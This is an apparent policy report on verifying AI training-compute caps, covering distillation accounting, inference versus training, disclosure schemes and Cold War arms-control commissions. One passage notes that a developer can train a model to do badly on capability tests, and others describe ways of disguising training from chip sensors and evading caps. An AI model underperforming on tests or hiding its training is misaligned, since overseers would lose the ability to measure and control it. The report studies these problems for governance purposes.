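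Their own framework for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre counts computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state. They put a teacher's probabilities in the second group, so they count the computation for running a fixed teacher but not for training it. They would exclude the computation used to generate reusable synthetic text, treating that text like text written by people. Nobody can easily tell which model wrote part of a dataset, and a company that generates its own data should not face a higher count than one that buys it.

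This distinction is hard to defend for strict distillation. A fixed teacher gives the same probabilities for a text whichever student is learning from them, so a developer could store those probabilities and reuse them for another student with the same set of tokens. By the framework's test, they look as reusable as finished text. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that distillation needs more work.

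European law points toward a broader count. Recital 111, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as synthetic data generation. That supports at least the teacher-output rule. It is less clear whether the teacher's training counts, because the Commission's rule on reused parameters does not cover a student that learns only from the teacher's outputs. The case for counting that training is strongest for an incognito teacher, because the company trained it only to improve its students.

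### The strongest objections

The student-only rule is easy to apply, but it makes old models too useful as teachers. A company could not lawfully train a new teacher above the cap, so the most likely teachers are models that already exist, many of them free to download. The company could use them to train one student after another, each below the cap.

Under the teacher-output rule, the computation counted may have little to do with how much the student learned. In the example, 100 billion tokens of a much stronger model's answers add only about 3% to the total. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) treats activities that use very little computation as negligible. That is a sensible way to limit paperwork, but a small set of good answers may matter more than its share of the computation implies. The rule also requires records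 of which outputs a company later trained on. Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure includes this information for a company that uses 19% of its computation to serve customers and trains on 2% of that.

The teacher-training rule has the opposite problem, because a small spam filter trained on a few thousand of the teacher's answers would get a count of at least 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Text on the web now includes a lot of model output, so under a strict version of the rule, almost every new model could count as a student of an older one. One public dataset, UltraFeedback, contains answers from 17 models, many from companies that have not disclosed how much computation they used to train them.

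Double counting would distort a limit on a company's total computation, but it does no harm under a cap on each model. If five students like the one in the example's first case learn from the same teacher, all six models together take 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, but their separate counts add up to 4.25 × 10^26. A regulator enforcing a cap on each model wants to know what went into that model and has no reason to add the counts together.

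Casper and colleagues' division by ownership is the most practical of these schemes when a company owns its teacher, because the company has the records. It works less well for a cap. They exempt open models partly because anyone can already use those models' capabilities, which is reasonable for a law that imposes duties on developers. But under a cap, it is most important to have a rule for old open models used as teachers.

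### How much did Chinese developers gain from Claude?

In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic argued that distillation lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently.

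Interconnects estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is a lot of data for post-training; Olmo 3, an open model that the essay's author helped build, used 20 billion tokens in a comparable stage. The two companies reportedly targeted Claude's ability to use tools and carry out long tasks, which was unusually strong. A company that cannot get enough chips can buy computation by querying a rival's model.

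The essay nevertheless concludes that the benefit was real but not crucial. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. A strong teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, and working out how to use them takes research. Most importantly, large-scale reinforcement learning depends on the student's own attempts at a task, and a company cannot replace those attempts with answers from Claude.

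DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives this last argument some support. Epoch AI reports that it scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. A teacher can still make reinforcement learning easier by first helping the student succeed on some of its attempts.

Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and the essay's author relies on synthetic data to build open models. On the published evidence, the more modest conclusion is better supported for DeepSeek than for the other two. Judging by the number of tokens, MiniMax and Moonshot had enough data to improve their models, but only a comparison with the same models trained without that data could show by how much.

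Counting the computation behind the teacher's output would add little to the total, even if the student benefited greatly from that output. Claude's size is not public, but a teacher with 500 billion parameters would need between 1.5 × 10^23 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP to generate that many tokens, which is at most 4% of the EU's threshold.

### Computation is only an input

All three rules measure what went into a model, not what it can do. The two used to match fairly well, when pre-training took 90–99% of a model's training computation, but Epoch AI argues that the match has been getting worse. OpenAI probably made its reasoning model o1 by adding less than 10% to the training computation of GPT-4o, yet o1 scored 77% on a set of PhD-level science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%. Part of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer, which no count of training FLOP would include.

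Further evidence came in December 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most of that year's Claude models took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He still considered computation an important basis for AI research. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June, although it expected the change to affect its own models more than those of most other companies.

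Erben and colleagues had recommended the opposite in 2025, raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They wanted to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and 10^25 would have covered too many. Anthropic's advice makes more sense for a regulator that wants to cover models that reach a particular level of ability, because doing so takes less computation each year.

Distillation may also affect what Anthropic's figure means, because the clarification that backslashN passed on does not mention teacher models. In a reply, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that one of the Claude Opus models had learned partly from the larger Mythos, which he thought had probably taken more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic has not confirmed this, but if he is right, that Opus model would fall below California's threshold under the student-only rule and above it under the teacher-training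 rule.

Missile export controls judge inherent capability by how far a missile could fly with a 500 kg payload, regardless of what it cost to develop or whether its designers borrowed from an older one. A student model's FLOP total is more like a development budget, which can be small if someone else did the hard work. This comparison is an inference, since none of the proposals on distillation mentions missile exports.

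A similar test for AI would avoid the question of whose computation counts, but it would be harder to carry out. Engineers can calculate a missile's range with an untried payload, but nobody can calculate a model's abilities from its parameters. Evaluators have to test the model, and a developer can train it to do badly on the tests. Pre-training loss is easier to obtain and requires no record of the teacher, but it would miss abilities that a model gained from reinforcement learning.

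As with modified models, such tests come too late for a cap meant to stop the training run. The EU's threshold lets companies predict their obligations before training, but the Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the high-risk class because of its capabilities. Under a cap, a regulator that found a student model too capable could still restrict its release, but would have to keep the parameters from spreading.

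## Telling inference from training

The three limits in the MIRI draft apply to training, so a company that stays within them can run its finished models as much as it likes. Inference leaves the model unchanged and is how customers benefit from AI. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could enforce a temporary pause by making companies use all their computation for inference. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes pacing as partly shifting computation from risky kinds of automated research toward inference and new applications.

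The exemption for inference covers a great deal of computation. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025 and $4.1 billion on computation for research and development. On those figures, about 40% of its computation would have been exempt. Part of the $4.1 billion probably paid for inference too, because companies now train their models on text that their models produce. Companies can also get better answers from an unchanged model by running it for longer.

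### Better answers from the same model

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and it often does better if it can write more. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argued that this weakens any cap based on training compute. In his illustration, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train might perform like one that took 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much computation for inference. Few users could afford that for every task, but some might pay for it on a few important ones.

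Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested this argument against public benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He did the work as a MIRI fellow, and his conclusions are not necessarily the institute's. He grouped models by training computation and compared their scores at different numbers of output tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with a tenth as much computation needed 1.6 million.

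He puts the price of a tenfold saving in training at 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, or about 25 times as much. But 1.6 million is only 14 times 111,300, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. The table shows what each figure would imply if the same rate held for larger savings:

| Basis | Extra inference to replace 10 times the training | To replace 1,000 times the training |
|---|---|---|
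| Ord's illustration | About 22 times | 10,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate | About 25 times | About 16,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts | About 14 times | About 3,000 times |

These figures are close enough that Ruiloba Portilla and Ord do not really disagree about how much extra inference a given gain requires. The open question is how many tokens a company can add before more stop helping. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every half-year period he examined, and that models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ord also expects scores to level off, but he thinks companies are learning to delay the point at which they do. OpenAI's o3, for example, could use 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model.

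OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b are especially useful to compare because they came out on the same day and the larger had about nine times as much training. The smaller model took an estimated 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, below the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24, and the larger took 4.9 × 10^24, above it. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark. It also gained five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, although the smaller model gained more on one easier benchmark. If that pattern is general, then on the hardest tasks, which are a cap's main concern, extra inference is a poor substitute for training.

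The evidence has some weaknesses. Most of the graphs compare different models, so a weak model that writes at great length can make it look as if extra tokens don't help. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, where a model makes many separate attempts and a filter picks the best. Finally, it counts tokens rather than computation. A model with less training usually has fewer parameters, so each token takes less computation. If it had a third as many parameters, generating 14 times as many tokens would take less than five times the computation.

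Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds are still useful but should account for the capability that inference can add. His data seem to support this. A government worried about what a 10^25 FLOP model can do today has a reason to set its cap closer to 10^24. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models post-trained for long reasoning, but he accepts that this would blur a rule whose main attraction is its clarity.

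### When inference is part of training

In reinforcement learning, the parameters change only when the developer trains on the model's attempts. Writing the attempts is ordinary inference, and it can take most of the computation. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as writing one. If the developer trains on every attempt, writing them takes about a quarter of the total. If it trains on one attempt in three, writing all of them takes about half, and if it trains on one in ten, about 77%. Writing usually takes an even larger share of chip time, because chips tend to work less efficiently when they write text one token at a time.

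A training run's legality can depend on whether the compute used to generate the model's attempts counts toward the limit. Suppose a developer trains an old 100-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens of the model's own attempts, after discarding two attempts for each one kept. The parameter updates take 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is under the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23. Generating the attempts, including the discarded ones, takes another 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP and puts the total over the limit. The draft's definition of training includes reinforcement learning, so the better reading is that this compute counts. Ord reads the EU's AI Act the same way.

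According to Ord, xAI reportedly used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, roughly 10^26 FLOP.

Ord worries more about a loop in which a company runs a model for longer to get better answers, trains a new model to give those answers quickly, and then repeats this with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, using a search through possible moves, then trained to predict the moves that search would select. After 40 days it could play at a professional level without any search. Good answers are easy to recognise in Go because each game has a clear winner. Ord said in 2025 that no company had yet made the method work for language models.

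Ruiloba Portilla found this argument harder to dismiss than the one about deployed models. He could not observe such a loop in public data, but he found that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks had been falling about 73-fold a year, so the answers a company would need are becoming very cheap. The estimate is rough. Averaging the same data another way, with one outlier removed, gives 27-fold, but either rate would soon make the loop affordable.

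This loop matters more for a cap than long reasoning by a finished model does. A rule that exempts all inference would exempt most of the loop's computation, even though the model would still become more capable.

### What an outside observer can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, studied what the companies that rent out AI chips could learn about a customer's work without reading its code or data. Several kinds of evidence can help separate training from inference:

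- **Communication between chips.** In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. A service for customers constantly receives questions and sends answers.
- **Memory.** Training has to store intermediate results and data for updating the parameters, most of which inference does not need. The flow of data in and out of memory also helps show how much work a chip is doing.
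- **Power.** Training includes calculations that inference leaves out, and they change how much current a chip draws from moment to moment.
- **Provider records.** Bills show how many chips a customer had, for how long, and often how they were connected. This sets an upper limit on how much training the customer could have done.

Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that the providers often already collected much of this information to run their services more efficiently. At the time, there was little direct evidence on how well it could distinguish training from inference. The paper cites a classifier with 95% accuracy, but that system distinguished between ten kinds of AI model.

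In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. Training stood out mainly because of the moment when the chip updates the model's parameters. Their attempts to disguise training lowered detection in some cases and slowed the training by 28% to 69%.

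*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a system that learns what the operator's declared work looks like and flags anything different, so it needs no examples of training. In a test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work, which an inspector would have to obtain first.

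Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's used a very small model. An error rate that is low for one chip can also produce an unmanageable number of false alarms across a data centre. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour, although inspectors could reduce that by requiring several chips to agree. The results are still encouraging, because inspectors with their own sensors do not have to rely on the operator's reports.

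A more basic limit is that these signals show what a chip is doing but not how its output is later used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI report, predicts that a model answering questions about sports would look very similar to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. By the same logic, a chip generating attempts for reinforcement learning should look much like one generating answers for customers. Even with a perfect sensor, a regulator could not tell which answers a company later trained on.

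### Compute allocation disclosures

The AI Futures Project, a research group that wants to slow AI development, proposes to get that information from company records. In its scheme of verified compute allocation disclosures, each AI company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen, who published the detailed version in November 2026, illustrate it with an invented company before and after a slowdown:

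| Use of computation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer traffic that feeds into training has its own row because Dean and Larsen add it to the capabilities total, which is 66% before the slowdown and 20% after. This traffic counts whether the company trains on the answers directly or paraphrases them first. Suppose a company with a 15% cap uses 14% of its computation for capabilities research and 50% to serve customers. Training on a fiftieth of that customer traffic would bring its total to exactly 15%, while training on a tenth would bring it to 19% and break the cap.

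Inference for the company's own use includes evaluations, coding assistants and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Dean and Larsen divide it by whether it improves capabilities. The log would record which model each job ran, whether the output went into training and which research jobs it started.

The rule then depends on the line between capabilities research and other research. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Their central examples are experiments on algorithms, data generation and training more capable models, but they admit that it is "hard to give a crisp definition". Westover and Sheffield propose a fuller definition and would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss useful capabilities research. They note that the most robust rule would count everything an AI company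 does, but they prefer a narrower one because it leaves room for safety research and for giving outsiders access to models, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if auditors found the line too hard to apply.

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They plan to use the time to agree on something more durable.

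*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives the main argument for starting with disclosure. Companies could break almost any rule that slows AI development by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Auditors therefore have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company has no others. Lifland also argues that a government should slow research as well as large training runs. Otherwise companies would accumulate better methods during the delay, and capabilities could jump once training resumed.

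### Objections to the proposal

The distinction between kinds of research may not hold up if companies want to get around it. Dean and Larsen agree that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's computation, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities work, the most the cap allows, might really be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap. That would weaken the slowdown but not cancel it, since the hypothetical company started at 66%.

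Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, would rather restrict which models a company may use internally. One way is a deployment lag, which would let a company use only models that are at least, for example, six months old for its AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think compute caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. They expect a cap to slow progress immediately and a lag to have more lasting benefits.

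Hubinger's alternative, a lag on all internal use, would avoid the hardest classification problem, because auditors would need to know which model a job ran but would not have to judge what the research was for. They would still have to separate internal work from service to customers, as Lifland points out, and check for hidden jobs, so the disclosures would still be necessary.

Others propose that auditors judge whether a model is safe and halt development if the company's case does not convince them. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would face great pressure to approve weak cases. He also thinks reviewing a model only when it is ready to deploy may be too late.

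*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* combines a hard cap on research computation with a rising tax below it and a separate limit on each training run. The tax would discourage companies from going right up to the cap, but it would also give every company, even those far below the cap, a financial reason to argue about how its computation is labeled.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that people endorse pacing without saying how it would work. The disclosure proposal at least answers that complaint. Part of the proposal is under way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computation and says the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

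### One set of answers under three rules

Suppose that a company's 100-billion-parameter model writes ten billion tokens of answers to programming questions. Writing them takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP, whatever happens to them afterwards. Training on them would take another 6 × 10^21, which counts as training under any rule. A regulator could classify the writing in three ways:

- A **form rule** asks what the chips did. Writing text is inference.
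- A **purpose rule** asks why the company ran the job.
- A **later-use rule** asks whether anyone trained on the output.

| What the company does with the answers | Form rule | Purpose rule | Later-use rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves them to a customer | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Uses them to evaluate the model, then deletes them | Exempt | Counts if the results guide work on a stronger model | Exempt |
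| Writes them as training data | Exempt | Counts | Counts |
| Serves them to a customer in March and trains on them in June | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt in March, counts from June |

Current sensors could check only the form rule, but it would exempt the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. The purpose rule covers evaluations that help a company choose between training methods, which can matter a great deal even if the company never trains on the answers. But an auditor has to decide what the company intended, and a company can run the same evaluation for both safety and capabilities.

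A later-use rule requires a reliable record of what went into training, but no judgement about motives. Its drawback is that a computation's classification can change later. In the last row, the company's March disclosure was correct when published but understated the total by June. A workable rule would probably count the computation in the period when the company trains on the answers.

Dean and Larsen classify customer traffic by its later use and internal work by something close to its purpose. This division is sensible. Customers ask questions for their own reasons, so the company's purpose is little help in classifying that traffic, while a rule based only on later use would miss evaluations.

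### What a visible difference would look like

Nuclear and conventional Tomahawks raised a similar problem. Negotiators banned both kinds on land and relied on uninspected declarations of the nuclear ones at sea. A rule that counted all of a company's inference would resemble the ban, and unaudited disclosures would resemble the declarations. This comparison is this report's interpretation and does not appear in any of the proposals. It is also imperfect, because a missile carries one warhead at a time, while a company can send an answer to a customer and keep a copy for training.

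Under SALT II's strictest standard, a visible difference had to relate to function. A data centre's network might provide such a difference, whereas a sign reading "inference only" would not. Large training runs usually rely on very fast links among thousands of chips, while a company can serve a model from many small groups of chips with fast links only inside each group. Inspectors could examine the cables and switches without seeing anyone's data.

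Companies would lose some flexibility, because they now often train a model on a large cluster and then use the same chips to serve it. The difference between training and inference clusters may also matter less over time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND Corporation working paper, notes that training spread over many smaller clusters is increasingly successful.

Even a reliable difference of this kind would show only that a building was unsuited to a large training run. A model running there could still generate millions of attempts at reinforcement learning tasks, and the company could train on those attempts elsewhere. To detect this, an auditor would have to trace the text from the building to the training cluster.

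## Who decides a doubtful case

An auditor may be able to trace a model's answers into a training cluster, but somebody still has to rule on whether they count toward the cap. A procedure for doubtful cases has to specify who decides, what evidence they see and whether the disputed activity may continue in the meantime. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over many of their doubtful cases in a private committee in Geneva, where each had a veto, and they never appointed a judge to decide them.

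### A committee of two

The two countries created the Standing Consultative Commission under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles, and later used it for SALT I and SALT II. Its first task, in the treaty text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, was to consider compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". Each country sent a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation, and there was no neutral chair to break a tie, so the commission could decide only what both governments accepted. It also could not impose penalties (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017).

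Each government chose what information to give. The meetings were private, and the commission could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Secrecy let a government stop a disputed activity without admitting it had been wrong. According to an American commentary on the treaty, reposted by the Danish site Fredsakademiet, every Soviet activity the United States questioned in the early years either stopped or turned out to have a satisfactory explanation.

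The commissioners could also fill gaps in definitions. The treaty banned testing air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode" but did not define the phrase. The commissioners agreed that a radar was not being tested in this mode merely because a long-range missile crossed its field of view during normal operation. The radar also had to be doing something that only a missile-defence radar does, or working together with one. Under the agreed text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative Commission*, any remaining doubts go back to the commission for a "mutually acceptable" answer.

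### The agenda for October 1985

By the mid-1980s the commission was settling very little. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) contains the American agencies' preparatory paper for its 29th session. The agencies had 17 subjects to decide on and six earlier Soviet complaints to answer, including one about American missiles in Europe. A covering note described the executive branch as "once again highly fractured".

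The commission had just had one success. The Soviets sometimes operated air-defence equipment during missile-defence tests, and the Americans worried that this would help the Soviets turn ordinary air-defence missiles into missile defences. In June 1985 the commissioners signed an understanding that limited one of the three kinds of joint operation that American intelligence distinguished. By late September the United States had seen no further cases of that kind, although the other two continued. The understanding was probably easier to reach because it set a rule for future conduct and neither side had to admit a violation.

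One of several obstacles to the other complaints was vague language. The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* quotes the treaty's ban on "automatic or semi-automatic or other similar systems for rapid reload" of missile-defence launchers, but the treaty did not define "rapid". The United States complained that the Soviets had reloaded launchers in "a relatively short period of time" in 1983. The Soviet commissioner replied that this could mean an hour, a day or a year. He also recalled that an American negotiator, discussing ICBM launchers in 1975, had taken rapid reload to mean minutes or perhaps an hour or two, and certainly not days. The State Department advised against discussing the word "rapid" until Washington had agreed on its own definition.

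Secrecy about evidence was another obstacle. The Pentagon wanted to tell the Soviets the date of a reload, but the director of central intelligence objected that the Soviets must already know when they had tested their own launchers. Reagan had also found that a Soviet submarine missile broke SALT II's throw-weight rules. Most agencies and the American commissioner recommended not raising the violation, because a complaint might reveal how the United States had detected it. The Pentagon disagreed, fearing that the Soviets would use the same technique on a larger missile.

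The Soviets said they had converted some of their Myasishchev bombers into tankers, which would keep their total within the SALT II limit. American intelligence thought that some of the supposed tankers were still bombers. The two countries had agreed on procedures for dismantling missile launchers but not bombers. The State Department proposed accepting a new Soviet procedure for dismantling missile submarines in return for one covering bombers, which might force the Soviets to give up as many as 30 aircraft. The Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs opposed this, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to wait.

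Because Washington was so divided, repeating old positions was easiest. For many of the complaints, the agencies proposed an approach "substantively unchanged" from the previous session. Several agencies wanted to drop the Backfire complaint because the latest intelligence no longer supported a production rate above 30 bombers a year. Most of those agencies also noted that the Arctic deployments the United States had complained about had not recurred.

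### The later commissions

The INF Treaty and the two START agreements had commissions of their own. These also worked by consensus, but had better evidence to discuss.

| Commission | Agreement | Evidence beyond each side's own sensors | Role in doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission | ABM Treaty, SALT I and SALT II | Voluntary answers | Agree on interpretations and dismantling procedures |
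| Special Verification Commission | INF Treaty | Declared data, and inspections until 2001 | Resolve complaints and improve verification |
| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission | START I | Declared data, inspections and flight-test telemetry | Also settle how the treaty applied to a new kind of strategic weapon |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission | New START | Declared data, inspections and some telemetry | Also consider whether a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging |

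Uppsala University (2026) compared verification systems and scored START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74) highest. It attributed their strength to political symmetry between the parties, not only to the danger of the weapons. That is plausible, since two countries with similar arsenals have similar reasons to accept inspectors. But either party could still veto a decision, however good the evidence. The INF Treaty's commission met about the 9M729 missile in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the dispute.

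The New START commission also took its decisions by consensus, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) explains, and it could not meet unless both countries attended. Russia called off a session planned for November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later. When New START expired in February 2026, its binding limits and the legal basis for inspections and data exchanges ended. The commission ended too, which left the United States and Russia without a standing body for disputes about long-range nuclear weapons.

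### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. This one was about 750 km from the nearest border and faced northeast, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet land.

The negotiators had worried about large radars because they take years to build and a nationwide missile defence would depend on them. A radar on the border that faces outward can warn of an attack but is badly placed to guide interceptors defending the interior. But the negotiators had exempted large radars for tracking objects in space, in any location, and the Soviets said that the disputed radar was one of these.

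In the commission, the Soviets gave technical reasons why the radar could not provide early warning. They also argued that nobody could establish a violation before the radar began to operate, and called stopping construction "out of the question". The timing argument had some force for the exemption, which depended on the radar's use, but much less for the location rule, since anyone could see where the radar stood and which way it faced. If the United States had accepted this argument, the Soviets could have finished the radar before anyone was allowed to object.

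The American delegation had instructions to demand that the Soviets dismantle the radar, to avoid detailed technical discussion and not to renew an offer of talks between experts. In late 1985 the Soviets offered to stop construction if the United States gave up modernising its radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, but Washington refused.

Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviets let a group of American congressmen visit the site in September 1987 and halted construction the next month. The American delegation to the 1988 treaty review had instructions, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, to seek the radar's removal but not to negotiate over the open complaints. The United States also said it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the dispute lasted. In September 1989 the Soviets agreed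 to dismantle the radar, and in October Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that it broke the treaty.

The American charge was therefore correct. There was weaker evidence for the further suspicion that the radar was part of a planned nationwide defence. Later Soviet accounts suggest that planners chose the site largely because building on the permafrost farther north would have been harder and more expensive. Although the United States had a clear rule and good photographs, the Soviet Union took six years to admit the violation, and did so only when its leadership wanted a new treaty more than the radar.

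### Where missile defence becomes strategic

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against "strategic" ballistic missiles but left defences against shorter-range ones, known as theatre missile defences, largely unrestricted. It set no numerical threshold between the two. By the 1990s the United States was developing faster theatre interceptors, and Russia worried that some could also stop its long-range missiles.

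The commission took up the question in late 1993, and the two presidents settled the main figures at Helsinki in March 1997. According to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), neither side would test theatre defences against targets faster than 5 km per second or with a range above 3,500 km. These figures fit together. Ignoring air resistance, the lowest launch speed that carries a ballistic missile a given distance is

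speed ≈ 7.9 km/s × √(2s ÷ (1 + s)), where s = sin(distance ÷ 12,742 km)

and the angle is in radians. This gives about 5.2 km per second for 3,500 km, 6.1 for 5,500 km and 7.2 for 10,000 km. A defence tested only against the permitted targets would never have faced anything as fast as an ICBM, so its owner could not be confident of stopping one.

The negotiators also set a limit on interceptor speed, because faster interceptors can defend a larger area. A system whose interceptors stayed at or below 3 km per second in tests was lawful if its targets also stayed within the limits. The negotiators could not agree on faster systems, which were more worrying. They applied the same target limits to these and banned space-based interceptors, but left each country to judge whether its own faster systems complied, subject to further talks. The United States and Russia added that they had no plans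 for interceptors faster than 5.5 km per second on land or 4.5 km per second at sea.

The commission finished its work on August 21, 1997, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *ABM Treaty Demarcation Agreement* (1997). The Acronym Institute reports that in September the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed two statements containing the limits, along with a memorandum that made the four former Soviet states parties to the ABM Treaty.

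None of this took effect, although the commission had produced usable definitions. The Senate had required President Clinton to submit the memorandum for approval, and many Republican senators opposed the ABM Treaty itself. Clinton never sent the package. Russia's parliament approved it in 2000, but in December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States was leaving the treaty, as *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records.

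### What the draft AI agreement would do

The United States and China have a formal dialogue on AI, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), but no body that rules on disputed AI training. The draft by Scher and colleagues would create two. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body under the Council would run the system day to day. The Council would appoint that body's Director-General for four years and could recall them.

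Either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes to a training run above the draft's monitoring threshold. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list for such a run. The technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the Director-General considers safe, even above the general ceiling.

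Under the draft, the Director-General could change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Each Council member could also veto the technical body's decisions. The draft does not specify whether a veto could end an emergency change within the thirty days.

Much depends on what happens when the United States and China disagree:

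| Question | Result of a disagreement |
|---|---|
| May this run begin? | It does not begin |
| May developers use this new technique in large runs? | It stays off the list |
| Should an emergency threshold last beyond thirty days? | The old threshold returns |
| Should inspectors visit a suspected secret site? | No inspection under the agreement |
| Did a member break the agreement? | No finding |

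Disagreement would stop a declared run but protect a country suspected of a secret one. The Standing Consultative Commission had the same problem with suspected violators, although this comparison is an inference from the texts. The draft does speed up disputes by requiring an accused country to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But its voting rules don't stop the accused country from vetoing a finding against itself.

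A country with credible evidence could then take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The Council would review them afterwards. Scher and colleagues present these actions as a last resort, but the possibility of them would make a deadlock over doubtful evidence far more dangerous than a deadlock in Geneva was in 1985.

A different voting rule for inspections would help. Scher and colleagues model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Under that rule, either country in a council of two could obtain an inspection even if the other objected.

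### Should a doubtful case count?

The best argument for presuming that doubtful activities are covered is that their owner knows the most about them. In 1985 the American agencies wanted to tell the Soviets that they must bear "the burden of explanation", but the commission could not enforce that. Under the draft, a developer would have to explain its run before starting, and chips that inspectors could not check would have to be switched off. Scher and colleagues cite the American law on nuclear secrets as a precedent, since that law restricts information about atomic weapons from the moment someone creates it, unless the government releases it.

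Delay also favours whoever is breaking the rule. The American instructions on the SS-25 called that violation irreversible because "knowledge gained cannot be eradicated". The same applies to a trained model, because anyone who has its parameters can copy them quickly.

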